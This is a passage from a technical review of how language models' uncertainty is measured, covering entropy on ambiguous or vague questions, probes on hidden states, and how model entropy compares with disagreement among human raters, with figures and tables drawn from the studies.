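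The clarification rates were 3.5% for Llama, 0.7% for Qwen and zero for Gemma. These rates are poor estimates of what the models would do in conversation, because the prompt told them to give only the answer, in one sentence.

### Vague medical questions

Entropy did worse in medicine. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) took clear questions from three medical datasets and had a language model make each one vague by leaving out clinical details, using less specific terms or introducing a mild contradiction, which is arguably not ambiguity. Human checkers agreed with more than 95% of the rewrites.

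The researchers tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them specialised in medicine. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy's AUROC for telling vague questions from clear ones ranged from 0.45 to 0.62 and averaged 0.55. The AUROC for average token entropy ranged from 0.32 to 0.60. An AUROC of 0.32 means that the clear question had the higher token entropy in about two thirds of the pairs of one vague and one clear question. Asking the model directly about ambiguity worked better on average, but its AUROC varied from 0.44 to 0.83.

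The results may be poor partly because many of the clear questions were hard. Even when Liu and colleagues replaced nearly all of the vague questions from one dataset with the clear originals, Qwen2.5-7B got only 59% right. A model can have high entropy either because it lacks the medical knowledge to answer a clear question or because a vague question leaves out details about the patient. The matched trivia test was easier in this respect, since high entropy on a clear question counted as a success for entropy if the model got the question wrong.

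A small classifier trained on the models' internal states did far better, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 1.00, though some of this success may come from the style of the rewrites. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) raises this concern about an earlier study that compared original questions with reworded ones. It reports AUROCs of only about 0.71 to 0.73 from internal states on AmbigQA, where real users wrote both the ambiguous and the clear questions.

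Liu and colleagues then simulated clarification by swapping in the clear original of each vague question the classifier flagged. Accuracy rose by 4.8 to 17.5 percentage points, with an average of 9.5, so the missing details clearly matter. But every question in this test was vague, so flagging all of them would have been the best policy, and the gain doesn't account for the annoyance to users asked to clarify questions that were already clear.

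### Low entropy on ambiguous inputs

Entropy misses ambiguity whenever a model settles on one reading without mentioning the others, as when it always answers "Scarlett Johansson".

On AmbigQA, semantic entropy's AUROC for detecting ambiguity was 0.55 with GPT-3.5, 0.57 with GPT-4 and 0.54 with Llama 3.1 8B. On AmbiEnt it was 0.58 with GPT-5.4-mini. So an ambiguous item was only slightly more likely than a clear one to have the higher entropy.

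Lee and colleagues' F1 scores give a better idea of how often entropy is low on ambiguous inputs. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are ambiguous with the share of ambiguous items that get flagged. Semantic entropy's best F1 on AmbiEnt was 0.422. With 75 ambiguous items and 75 clear ones, that means flagging 23 of the ambiguous items and 11 of the clear ones. Flagging everything would have scored 0.667, so the search for the best threshold must have excluded the lowest entropy value. The most likely explanation is that most of the other 52 ambiguous items (69% of the 75) had an entropy of zero. The best F1 on AmbigQA was nearly as low (0.446), so the pattern there is probably similar.

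Entropy can stay low on an ambiguous question for several reasons. The model may not know the other readings. Tang and colleagues distinguish the ambiguity of a question from the part of it that a given model can act on, and a model that has only learned about the 2016 film has no alternative to offer. Or the model may know both films and pick one anyway. Tang and colleagues cite work by Su and Cardie in which models often recognised that a question was ambiguous when asked, but otherwise just answered it. *Why Don't You Know?* adds that a model may give a generic answer that fits several readings.

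To find out which readings of a question a model can answer, Tang and colleagues ask it several times to list all plausible answers. The model then writes a clarified question for each answer and answers that question repeatedly. They keep an answer if it is the most frequent response to its clarified question and its frequency passes a threshold. The resulting lists were the closest to the reference answers in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. The procedure checks consistency but not truth, so a wrong actor would stay on the list if the model always gave that name for the 1967 film.

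*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) reports that models' distributions were flatter on a statement about a statistical association that could be read as causal or not. But a small model had low entropy when it misclassified the word "bug" in a software context. The paper presents these examples as encouraging evidence that high entropy signals real ambiguity or difficulty. That may be true, but a few examples cannot show how often ambiguous items have low entropy, and the results on AmbigQA and AmbiEnt suggest that this is common.

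### Does knowing which questions are ambiguous help?

If entropy means different things on ambiguous and clear questions, knowing which questions are ambiguous should help an evaluator predict errors. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested this with five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and six uncertainty scores. They counted an answer as right if it matched any valid reading of the question, whereas in the matched test any direct answer to a vague question counted as an error.

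Scores were less informative on ambiguous questions. On AmbigQA, semantic entropy was rated on the same kind of scale as in the matched test. For Llama 3.1 8B, its rating was 0.68 on clear questions and 0.46 on ambiguous ones. For Qwen3-14B, the ratings were 0.54 and 0.30.

The researchers then trained a small network to turn the scores into a prediction of error. One variant had two such networks, one for ambiguous questions and one for clear ones. It chose between them using the dataset's ambiguity labels, or blended their outputs according to a classifier's estimate of how likely the question was to be ambiguous. These are the ratings for Qwen3-14B:

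| Dataset and score | No ambiguity label | Dataset's label | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| AmbigQA, all six scores | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA, iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |
| TriviaQA, all six scores | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

Staliūnaitė and colleagues conclude that ambiguity information improves error prediction, and suggest that predicted labels work so well because they are probabilities rather than yes-or-no values. The results in the iterative-prompting row suggest another explanation. The iterative-prompting score measures how much a model's answers depend on earlier answers included in the prompt. Adding the dataset's ambiguity labels did not improve this score's rating, but adding the predicted labels nearly tripled it. The classifier that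 predicted the labels had an AUROC of only 0.62 for ambiguity on TriviaQA, where the dataset's labels came from a language model. The classifier probably picked up other signs of error, which would help most when the error predictor has only one weak score.

The dataset's labels are the cleaner test of whether ambiguity itself matters. Adding them to semantic entropy improved its rating by 0.05 on AmbigQA and 0.03 on TriviaQA. The gain was 0.02 or less when the predictor already had all six scores.

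On a third dataset, of yes/no questions with conflicting evidence, the labels raised semantic entropy's rating from 0.09 to 0.97. This happened because both "yes" and "no" counted as correct on every ambiguous question, so the label alone was enough to tell that the answer would be marked correct.

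## Evidence from inside the model

A model that always names Scarlett Johansson as the voice of the snake has zero output entropy, whether it learned about both films or never learned about the 1967 one. Its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, may still differ between the two cases. The proof that no function of the output distribution can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty does not extend to activations, because inputs with the same output distribution can have different activations. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reviews studies in which activations indicated that a question was unanswerable before the model declined to answer it. It concludes that activations can contain information about reliability that is missing from the outputs.

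### How a probe works

A language model keeps a hidden state for each token, a list of thousands of numbers that every layer updates. The last layer's version determines the probabilities of the next token. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a hidden state, and building one takes four steps:

1. Run the model on many questions and record the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer and token, such as the last token of the question.
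2. Label each question, for example by whether the model answered it correctly.
3. Train the classifier to predict the label from $h$. The usual choice is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of the label as $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)})$ and learns the weights $w$ and the constant $b$.
4. Test it on new questions, preferably from a different dataset.

If the probe does well, the hidden states contain information that predicts the label, in a form that a simple classifier can extract. But the model may not use this information, and the information may not be about uncertainty. For example, if the model usually gets questions about proteins wrong, a probe trained to predict errors might only learn to recognise those questions. Testing the probe on other subjects helps to rule this out.

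To show that a model uses some information, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its behaviour changes. Liu and colleagues cite one such experiment, by Tigges and colleagues, in which removing a "sentiment" direction from the hidden states made the model's predictions less accurate. In the uncertainty studies below, researchers only read the activations.

A failed probe is also weak evidence that the model lacks the information. The information may be present in a form the probe cannot use, or the probe may have had too few examples to learn from.

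### Predicting entropy and errors from one pass

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict whether a question's semantic entropy was high or low. For each question, they recorded one hidden state and sampled ten answers, then used the entropy of those answers to set the label. Training therefore doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and the trained probe can make its prediction without sampling.

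Across four datasets and models of up to 70 billion parameters, the probes predicted high entropy with AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.95. They did only slightly worse when applied to the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

The probe for Llama-2 7B scored highly on one dataset, BioASQ, but Kossen and colleagues think it did so largely by recognising yes/no questions. BioASQ contains many of these, and they usually have low semantic entropy because they allow few different answers.

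More encouragingly, when the researchers gave the same model a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell by nearly three quarters. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training data included no such passages.

The probes could also predict wrong answers. On familiar tasks they did about as well as probes trained directly on correctness, and on new tasks their AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher. Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is easier to predict because it is a property of the model, while correctness depends on outside labels that can be noisy. Calculating semantic entropy from samples still worked better than either kind of probe.

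These results show that the spread of a model's answers can largely be predicted from its activations before it answers. Because the probes are trained to predict entropy, even a perfect probe would miss the same confident errors that entropy misses, so the results aren't evidence that activations contain information entropy lacks.

Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, looked for self-assessment instead, using a method that requires no training. Their prompt asks the model whether it can answer a question accurately, yes or no. They then apply the model's output layer to the hidden states of the last few tokens at every layer, without generating a reply. This gives a probability of "yes" at each point, and they average these probabilities, giving the most weight to the last layer and token.

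The average AUROC for predicting whether the model would answer correctly was 0.60 for a model with 3.8 billion parameters, 0.64 for one with 8 billion and 0.67 for one with 14 billion. With only the last layer and token, it was 0.60, 0.56 and 0.61. In the two larger models, earlier layers and tokens therefore contained some information about likely errors that the final "yes" probability did not.

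The method's main advantage is speed. On school mathematics problems with the largest model, it had an AUROC of 0.668 and took 0.3 seconds per question, compared with 0.600 and 152 seconds for semantic entropy. The probability of the model's answer did slightly better (0.685, in 25 seconds), although the paper describes its own method as the best in this comparison.

### Knowable and unknowable tokens

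A probe that detects errors on questions with one right answer does not have to distinguish ignorance from spread over several valid continuations. Ordinary text contains both. For example, "Vänern is" has many correct continuations, but "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one, so spread there would suggest ignorance.

In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's hidden states differ between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty even when entropy is about the same. The true distribution of next tokens is unknown, so they used a larger model as a stand-in. When LLaMA 7B was uncertain about a token and LLaMA 30B was nearly certain, they labelled the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. When both were uncertain, they labelled it as approximately aleatoric.

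The two models' entropies tend to rise and fall together, so a probe could do well just by estimating the small model's entropy. To prevent this, the researchers used only tokens on which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. They also matched the two groups on the preceding token, because models are often uncertain after certain tokens, such as a full stop.

On Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, a linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.54 for the best entropy threshold. Without further training, the same probe scored 0.82 on computer code, 0.79 on European Parliament proceedings and 0.88 on question-and-answer forums. Probes for a smaller model, Pythia 1.4B, scored lower, with 0.87 on Wikipedia and 0.67 on code.

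This is the best evidence here that activations distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that entropy cannot separate, but it has three weaknesses. First, the researchers made the task easier by leaving out tokens on which the larger model was only moderately uncertain. When they included those tokens, using a 65-billion-parameter model for the labels, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 75%.

The labels are also imperfect, as Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge. If neither model has learned a fact, the small model's missing knowledge counts as aleatoric uncertainty, so the probe predicts only whether a larger model would be confident.

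Finally, they compared the probe with entropy, not with the full token distribution. The tokens labelled epistemic tended to be dates, names and technical terms. A distribution split among "1911", "1912" and "1913" differs greatly from one split among "a", "located" and "one", even if their entropies are equal. Some of what the probe learned may therefore be visible in the token distribution too.

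Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a test that needs no larger model. They showed the model a copy of the text completed with one of its own candidate tokens, then the original text again, and measured how readily it repeated the candidate. They expected the model to repeat the candidate if it lacked a fact, but not if it had learned that the text has many good continuations. The test's AUROC was 0.68 to 0.71 for LLaMA 7B, but only 0.61 for LLaMA 30B and close to chance for the Pythia models.

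### Missing features in questions about a text

Bakman and colleagues connect hidden states to epistemic uncertainty mathematically, using its definition as KL divergence from the true distribution. They imagine the same model with a perfect prompt, one that brings its predictions as close as possible to the truth. If $h^*$ is the last-layer hidden state with that prompt, $h$ is the actual one, and $W$ is the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores, then

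$$\mathrm{KL} \le 2\,\|W\|\,\|h^*-h\|$$

This holds because moving the hidden state changes each token's score by at most $\|W\|$ times the distance moved. Each token's log probability then changes by at most twice the largest change in any token's score.

Nobody knows $h^*$, so Bakman and colleagues guess which features it would have that $h$ lacks. For questions about a supplied text, they choose reliance on the text, comprehension of it, and honesty. They find the direction for honesty by running the model with the instructions "be honest" and "be a liar" and looking for the main pattern in the differences between the hidden states. They find the other two directions similarly. The uncertainty score combines the hidden state's values along the three directions, with weights fitted to predict whether answers are correct. The whole procedure uses 256 labelled examples.

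Bakman and colleagues tested their score with three models on questions about research papers, Wikipedia passages and stories. They rated each method on the scale where 0 is no better than discarding answers at random. Their score had the highest rating, or tied for it, in seven of the nine combinations of model and question type. For Llama 3.1 8B on research papers, it had a rating of 0.65, compared with 0.43 for semantic entropy and 0.60 for an ordinary probe trained on the same number of examples. Its one clear failure was with Mistral 7B on stories, where it had 0.39 and semantic entropy had 0.54. The researchers attribute this to stories that were too long for the model.

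The score works well, but its link to the theory is loose. The inequality gives only an upper limit on the KL divergence, so a large distance between hidden states does not imply a large divergence. The researchers also never measure that distance, and they fit and test the score on whether answers are correct. The features may not measure what their names suggest. When reliance on the text was the only feature used for Llama on stories, it had a rating of −0.17, worse than discarding answers at random.

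### How much the outputs leave out

A trained probe has two advantages over plain entropy, access to activations and training on labelled examples, so comparing the two doesn't show how much each advantage contributes. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) separates these advantages by training classifiers to predict correctness from four points in the computation: the updates that individual parts of the network make to the hidden state, the hidden state itself, the token probabilities and the meanings of sampled answers. Each point depends on the one before, so later points can lose information but not add it.

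They started with features from the model's main answer and the meanings of 20 sampled answers, then added features from the earlier points one at a time. These are the AUROCs on two sets of factual questions:

| Dataset and model | Meanings only | Token probabilities added | Hidden state added | Updates added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 7B instruction-tuned | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.910 |
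| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 7B base | 0.884 | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.901 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B instruction-tuned | 0.882 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.900 |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5 7B instruction-tuned | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.965 | 0.960 |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5 7B base | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.912 | 0.921 |
| PopQA, Llama 3.1 8B instruction-tuned | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.913 |

Adding the hidden state raised the AUROC by less than 0.01 for two of the models and by 0.024 and 0.036 for the instruction-tuned Qwen model. Liang and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may change where the model stores information about correctness. But the instruction-tuned Llama model improved very little, so this is at best part of the explanation.

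Another experiment split the hidden state into a part that strongly affects the token probabilities and a part that barely affects them. The second part predicted correctness fairly well by itself, but adding it to the first hardly improved the predictions. So on factual questions, a classifier that uses detailed information from the outputs can recover most of what the activations indicate about errors. Standard scores such as average token entropy recovered less than the classifiers did, so much of the information these scores miss is present in the outputs but is lost when they are reduced to a single number.

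The hidden state helped most on confident errors, which entropy misses, though every classifier did worse on those. Whether this counts as "the model's own uncertainty" depends on the definition. The activations before a confident error may differ from those before a right answer, but learning the difference took a classifier and many graded answers, and the model itself may have no way of using it.

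### Why probes did poorly on ambiguous questions

Tomov and colleagues trained probes to predict KL divergence and found them little better than output scores on ambiguous questions. They conclude that these probes cannot capture anything beyond the output distribution. Their results don't fully support this, since linear probes beat semantic entropy on MAQA for all six models, by 0.04 to 0.07. When the task was only to tell whether the KL divergence was above 1 bit, the linear probe for Gemma 3 12B had an AUROC of 0.69 on MAQA, compared with 0.56 for semantic entropy. On AmbigQA, semantic entropy did better.

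The linear probes were weak even on TriviaQA, where ambiguity is not an issue. Their concordance for the three base models was about 0.65, well below semantic entropy's. They evidently missed information that was available from the models' answers, so their failure on ambiguous questions is poor evidence that the activations contain nothing useful.

A shortage of training data may have contributed, since Tomov and colleagues trained on only two thirds of MAQA's 468 questions at a time. But the linear probes did no better on AmbigQA, which has more than five times as many questions. In Bakman and colleagues' tests, ordinary probes trained on just 256 examples predicted correctness with AUROCs of about 0.68 to 0.76.

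The most important difference is probably what the probe has to predict. On questions with one right answer, a probe can do well by estimating the model's confidence. When there are several valid answers, it has to detect a gap between the proportions in which the model gives those answers and their proportions in Wikipedia. A base model is unlikely to have that information in an easily usable form, because training would have rewarded the model for using it to correct its proportions. This argument is weaker for instruction-tuned models, which may encode several answers but always give the same one, yet the probes did no better on them.

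The labels that Ahdritz and colleagues used indicate whether a larger model predicts one likely continuation or many. They don't measure whether the small model gives each continuation the right probability. Activations could therefore distinguish a missing fact from an open choice without showing how far a model's answers to an open question are from the true distribution.

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) offers some indirect support for treating the two kinds of uncertainty as different signals. Probes trained on uncertainty created by making a model forget things, or by randomly switching off parts of it, improved on a standard probe in 11 of 12 settings. Probes trained on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions improved on it in only 8 of the 12. The difference is small, but it suggests that learning to recognise ambiguity does not fully substitute for learning to recognise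 missing knowledge.

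## Comparisons of model entropy with disagreement among human raters

Suppose raters split 60/40 between neutral and entailment on every item in a dataset, as they did on the dog item, and a model always gives those same probabilities. The usual calibration test compares the model's confidence in its top answer with how often that answer matches the majority label. The confidence is 60% and the answer always matches, so the model fails the test with an error of 40 percentage points.

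*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem in real data. It uses ChaosNLI, a dataset for which Nie and colleagues collected 100 new votes on each of a set of entailment items that had divided an earlier panel of five. An "oracle" that outputs the raters' proportions had an expected calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, a small older language model fine-tuned as a classifier for this task, scored 0.14, which counts as better on this metric. The oracle's error is one minus the average share of the majority label, so that label had 75% of the votes on average. The oracle could improve its score only by giving the majority label more probability than its share of the votes.

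Baan and colleagues conclude that the majority label is the wrong thing to calibrate against when people inherently disagree. They propose comparing the model with the raters on each item $x$. One of their measures is the human entropy calibration error:

$$\mathrm{EntCE}(x) = H(f(x)) - H(\bar\pi(x))$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's distribution and $\bar\pi(x)$ is the share of raters who chose each label. EntCE is positive when the model's distribution is more spread out than the raters' votes and negative when it is less spread out. All three models in the earlier dog-item table have an EntCE of zero, including the one that favours a label nobody chose. Baan and colleagues therefore also measure the total variation distance between the two distributions and check whether the model ranks the labels in the same order as the raters.

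These measures can give very different results from expected calibration error, the usual measure. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a fitted constant, cut RoBERTa's expected calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03. The average size of its EntCE fell only from 0.30 to 0.21, and its average distance from the votes fell from 0.26 to 0.22. After scaling, RoBERTa was far off on fewer items, but it was also almost exactly right on fewer.

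*Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects to treating the raters' proportions as the correct probabilities by definition, because the majority of many independent judges can be far more reliable than any one of them. If 101 people independently answer a factual question and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. A model that gives the majority answer a probability of 60% then matches the votes but is badly underconfident about the fact. This is a fair objection to calling EntCE a measure of calibration on every task. It does not affect using EntCE to test whether output entropy measures human disagreement, because the target there is the votes, whether or not the question has a correct answer.

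*Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (Lee, An and Thorne, 2023) found that the language models of the time failed to reproduce the distribution of human labels on entailment items, and did even worse on items with a lot of disagreement. Several newer studies test only whether a model's entropy is higher on items that divide people more.

### Emotions in Reddit comments

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, tested this on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that three to five raters each labelled by choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". They selected 2,000 comments: 500 on which all raters agreed, 500 on which no two raters shared a label, and 1,000 in between. Four language models each labelled every comment 40 times, ten times at each of four temperatures, without examples or training on the task.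 They used the share of a model's responses that named each emotion as the model's distribution. For comparison, they included a RoBERTa classifier trained on GoEmotions.

| Model | Spearman correlation with rater entropy | Jensen-Shannon divergence from raters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.228 | 0.558 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.204 | 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.219 | 0.584 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.235 | 0.453 |
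| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.471 | 0.299 |

The correlations for the four language models are too large to be chance but too small to be of much use for any single comment. The choice of comments probably inflates them, because extreme cases are easier to rank than the ones in between, and the sample contains a larger share of extreme cases than the full dataset. Raters agree completely on 13.6% of comments in the full dataset and disagree completely on 6.3%, while each of these groups makes up a quarter of the sample.

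Temperature made little difference between 0.3 and 1, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.22. At a temperature of 0, the correlations ranged from 0.11 for Qwen3-8B to 0.22 for GPT-5.4-mini. It is a little odd to find correlations at that setting, because repeated answers should be almost identical. If each model had given a comment the same label every time, every entropy would have been zero and the correlation undefined. Some of the variation in the labels must therefore come from something other than temperature.

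The four models also diverged widely from the raters on comments that every rater had labelled the same way, by an average of 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. Inoshita and colleagues infer that training on the task mainly helps with the clear cases. Among other things, training teaches a model how these raters use the 28 labels, such as where "annoyance" ends and "disapproval" begins. A model that hasn't learned this may spread its answers over several labels for a comment that no rater found difficult, which weakens the correlation.

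The models' labels correlated most strongly with the raters' when the wording made the emotion explicit. For "gratitude", the share of a model's responses with that label correlated at 0.59 to 0.76 with the share of raters who chose it. For "realization", which readers usually have to infer from context, the correlation was 0.05 to 0.18.

### Entailment items with a caption or a photograph

Riedler and colleagues compared their five raters with 13 vision-language models, models with 2 to 27 billion parameters that accept both text and images. They measured human uncertainty in two ways, by the entropy of the five votes and by the raters' lack of confidence in their own answers. Across both measures, the median Spearman correlation between model entropy and human uncertainty was 0.235 when the items used captions and 0.147 when they used photographs. Of the individual correlations, 88% were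 statistically significant with captions and 54% with photographs.

When raters saw a photograph along with the caption, they disagreed less on 63 of the 225 items and more on 85. Average rater entropy rose from 0.47 to 0.54 bits, a difference that could be due to chance. A photograph can resolve one doubt and raise another, as with the dogs that may or may not have been pitbulls. Riedler and colleagues also examined 850 pairs of explanations from items on which the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 157 of those pairs, the rater kept the same label but gave a different reason.

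The models, however, were much less accurate with photographs than with captions. The best accuracy against the majority label was 91.4% with captions and 61.8% with photographs. No model correctly labelled more than 42% of the contradictions. A different mix of correct labels could explain part of the drop, but all 13 models also did worse on the items whose majority label with the photograph was neutral.

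This comparison helps distinguish the two readings of entropy because switching to photographs made the task much harder for the models but barely changed average human disagreement. Entropy rose in 11 of the 13 models, as expected if entropy measures a model's own uncertainty. That reading also explains why entropy correlated less with human disagreement for photographs, since more of the models' entropy there came from difficulty with the image.

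Another reason to expect weak correlations is that raters who split three to two were still fairly confident in their own answers, for both photographs and captions. A model that behaved like one typical rater would put most of its probability on one label for a contested item, so its entropy would be low. For entropy to track disagreement, the model's distribution has to resemble the spread of answers across a population rather than one person's uncertainty.

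### Probabilities that the model writes down

In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B write out a probability for each label, instead of using samples or token probabilities. One task was to judge whether a news sentence is factual, opinion or a mixture, and the other was to judge whether an online comment is hate speech. The prompts were about the model's uncertainty over the right label, not about how a group of raters would vote.

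Their measure of "probability concentration" is one minus normalised entropy. They grouped texts by concentration and calculated agreement among the human raters in each group using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On 3,575 news sentences with five raters each, agreement rose with concentration for Luna and Sonnet 5, but the relation was weaker and uneven for Qwen3-32B. On hate speech, the relation was uneven at intermediate levels for all three models, although the most concentrated group always had the highest agreement.

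The strength of this relation is hard to judge. Alpha describes a group of texts, so it can't be compared with an item-by-item correlation of 0.2. Alpha also depends on how common each label is within the group. If raters call 95% of the comments in a group harmless, they would agree about 90% of the time by chance, and a few disagreements can lower alpha a lot.

Wang and Li also compared the models' full probabilities with a version that puts all the probability on the top label. The full probabilities were closer to the human votes in all six combinations of model and dataset. For Sonnet 5 on news sentences, the Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.130 with the full probabilities and 0.259 with the top label alone. For Luna on hate speech, the figures were 0.268 and 0.293.

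However, a model can match the raters' votes more closely than a single label does without using any information about the item. When five raters split three to two, a model that gives all three labels equal probability has a divergence of 0.20 from the votes, while a model that gives all its probability to the majority label has a divergence of 0.24.

A more convincing result comes from sentences to which a model gave the same top label. Among those it called factual, a higher probability generally went with a larger share of raters who also chose "factual". The same was true of opinion but not of "mixed". Since the label is the same throughout each comparison, the probabilities must contain some information about the votes that the label does not. (Wang and Li mainly wanted to know whether this information improves regressions that use a few human labels, which it does.)

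The three models distributed probability across the labels very differently. On hate speech, Luna assigned at least 95% probability to one label for 88% of the comments, compared with 52% for Qwen3-32B and 6% for Sonnet 5. An entropy threshold chosen for one model would therefore not work for another.

### Opinion surveys

The strongest correlations come from survey questions. In *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025) took 38 questions from the Pew Research Center, each with at least 5,079 respondents. They showed each question to language models with up to 8 billion parameters and asked them to choose the answer they most agreed with. Of eight uncertainty measures, the entropy over the ten most likely next tokens correlated best with the entropy of the respondents' answers, though less closely in the larger models. With only 38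 questions, these results are quite uncertain. They treat a correlation of 0.3 as significant, but at this sample size it falls just short of the usual 5% level.

A follow-up, *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Moore, Roberts and Watson, 2025), compared ten models with human answers to a much larger set of questions, 2,998 from the Roper Center's archive of American polls. Several kinds of entropy, including those over the answer letters, the whole vocabulary and the most likely tokens, had a correlation of at least 0.5 with human entropy in every model. This time, the correlations did not appear to weaken with model size.

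That is more than twice the figure for emotions, yet the models hardly matched the public in any other way. Their top answer was the most popular human answer 27% to 43% of the time, compared with about 26.5% for guessing. Their ranking of the options was essentially unrelated to the public's. It would be strange for a model to contain good information about how divided people are on a question but almost none about which answers they prefer.

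The number of options may explain much of the correlation between the model's entropy and people's. The questions had 3.77 options on average, but some had two and others had many more. For people and models alike, entropy can't exceed 1 bit with two options but can reach 2.32 bits with five. Suppose half the questions have two options and half have five, and average entropy is 0.8 bits on the first half and 1.8 bits on the second, for both people and the model, with a standard deviation of 0.3 bits within each half. Even if the model's entropy is unrelated to people's within each half, the correlation over all the questions is 0.74.

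Moore and colleagues report no adjustment for the number of answer options. Using normalised entropy, or comparing only questions with the same number of options, would show how much of the correlation remains. Until someone does that, the correlation of 0.5 is weak evidence that these models' entropy tracks disagreement from question to question.

The follow-up also compared the same measures with correctness on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Entropy over the answer letters was mildly to moderately higher on questions the models got wrong, and the effect was weakest for the smallest model. Because every MMLU question has four options, the problem above doesn't arise. The evidence that entropy measures the model's uncertainty is therefore cleaner than the evidence that it measures human disagreement, though it is not especially strong.

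### Spread across runs, prompts and models

If people disagree because each settles on a different reading, a group of models may be the better comparison. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) provide a way to check this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took yes/no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per task. One task was to decide whether a campaign message attacks an opponent. The three researchers labelled every text without discussing it, and 13 language models labelled the same texts using the same instructions.

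They measured model spread in three ways:

- They ran one model ten times on the same prompt at a temperature of 1 and recorded whether its label ever changed.
- They gave one model 64 versions of the prompt, made by switching six components on or off, such as the classification rules and the definition of the topic.
- They gave all 13 models the same prompt.

Repeated runs helped predict human disagreement for only some models. GPT-OSS 20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that split the human coders and on 11% of those that did not. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 31% and 13%. The gap between the two rates was 5 percentage points or less for the other five models, including Gemma 3 27B, which changed its label on only 2.0% and 0.9% of texts. When a score has only two values, its AUROC is 0.5 plus half this gap, so these results imply an AUROC of about 0.65 for GPT-OSS,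 0.59 for Llama and at most 0.53 for the rest.

Changing the prompt worked for more of the models. The table gives the average entropy of the labels, from 0 to 1 bit, for the seven tasks on which the human coders agreed most.

| Source of the spread | Coders unanimous | Coders split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 models, one prompt | 0.178 | 0.551 | 0.372 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, 64 prompts | 0.095 | 0.372 | 0.277 |
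| Qwen2.5 7B, 64 prompts | 0.121 | 0.358 | 0.237 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, 64 prompts | 0.088 | 0.306 | 0.218 |
| Gemma 3 27B, 64 prompts | 0.139 | 0.348 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 64 prompts | 0.195 | 0.404 | 0.209 |
| Gemma 3 12B, 64 prompts | 0.170 | 0.321 | 0.151 |
| Mistral 7B, 64 prompts | 0.412 | 0.383 | −0.029 |

The 13 models together had the largest gap, both here and on the seven tasks with less human agreement, so spread across models is probably the best of the three signals. Its lead over a single good model is uncertain, because the averages don't show how much the two groups of texts overlap. GPT-OSS had a larger relative gap, with almost four times as much entropy on the texts the coders disagreed on, compared with about three times for the 13 models together. The choice of a single model matters, because Mistral 7B's labels were very sensitive to the prompt but no more so on the texts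 the coders disagreed on.

The advantage of a panel makes sense if models resemble the raters in the entailment study. Gemma 3 27B gives the same answer each time, as a person mostly does, so asking it ten times reveals about as much disagreement as asking one person ten times. Asking several models can reveal more disagreement because they may give different answers on a borderline text.

The Bayesian split counts disagreement among models as epistemic uncertainty. On these texts, though, much of that disagreement coincides with disagreement among people, which researchers usually class as aleatoric. A large spread across models is therefore not clear evidence that the models lack knowledge.

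The three coders were also the researchers, so Nakamura and colleagues recruited 165 crowd workers to widen the sample. Each worker labeled 20 texts from one task, ten on which models agreed most and ten on which they agreed least. The researchers measured disagreement among the workers with Gini impurity, which for two labels is the chance that two random draws from the votes differ. Gini impurity was 0.14 higher on the texts that had divided the models, but only 0.10 higher on the texts that had divided the three coders. This suggests that a panel of models can predict disagreement in a new group of people at least as well as a few other people can. However, the researchers picked the texts from the extremes of model agreement, which favors the models in this comparison.

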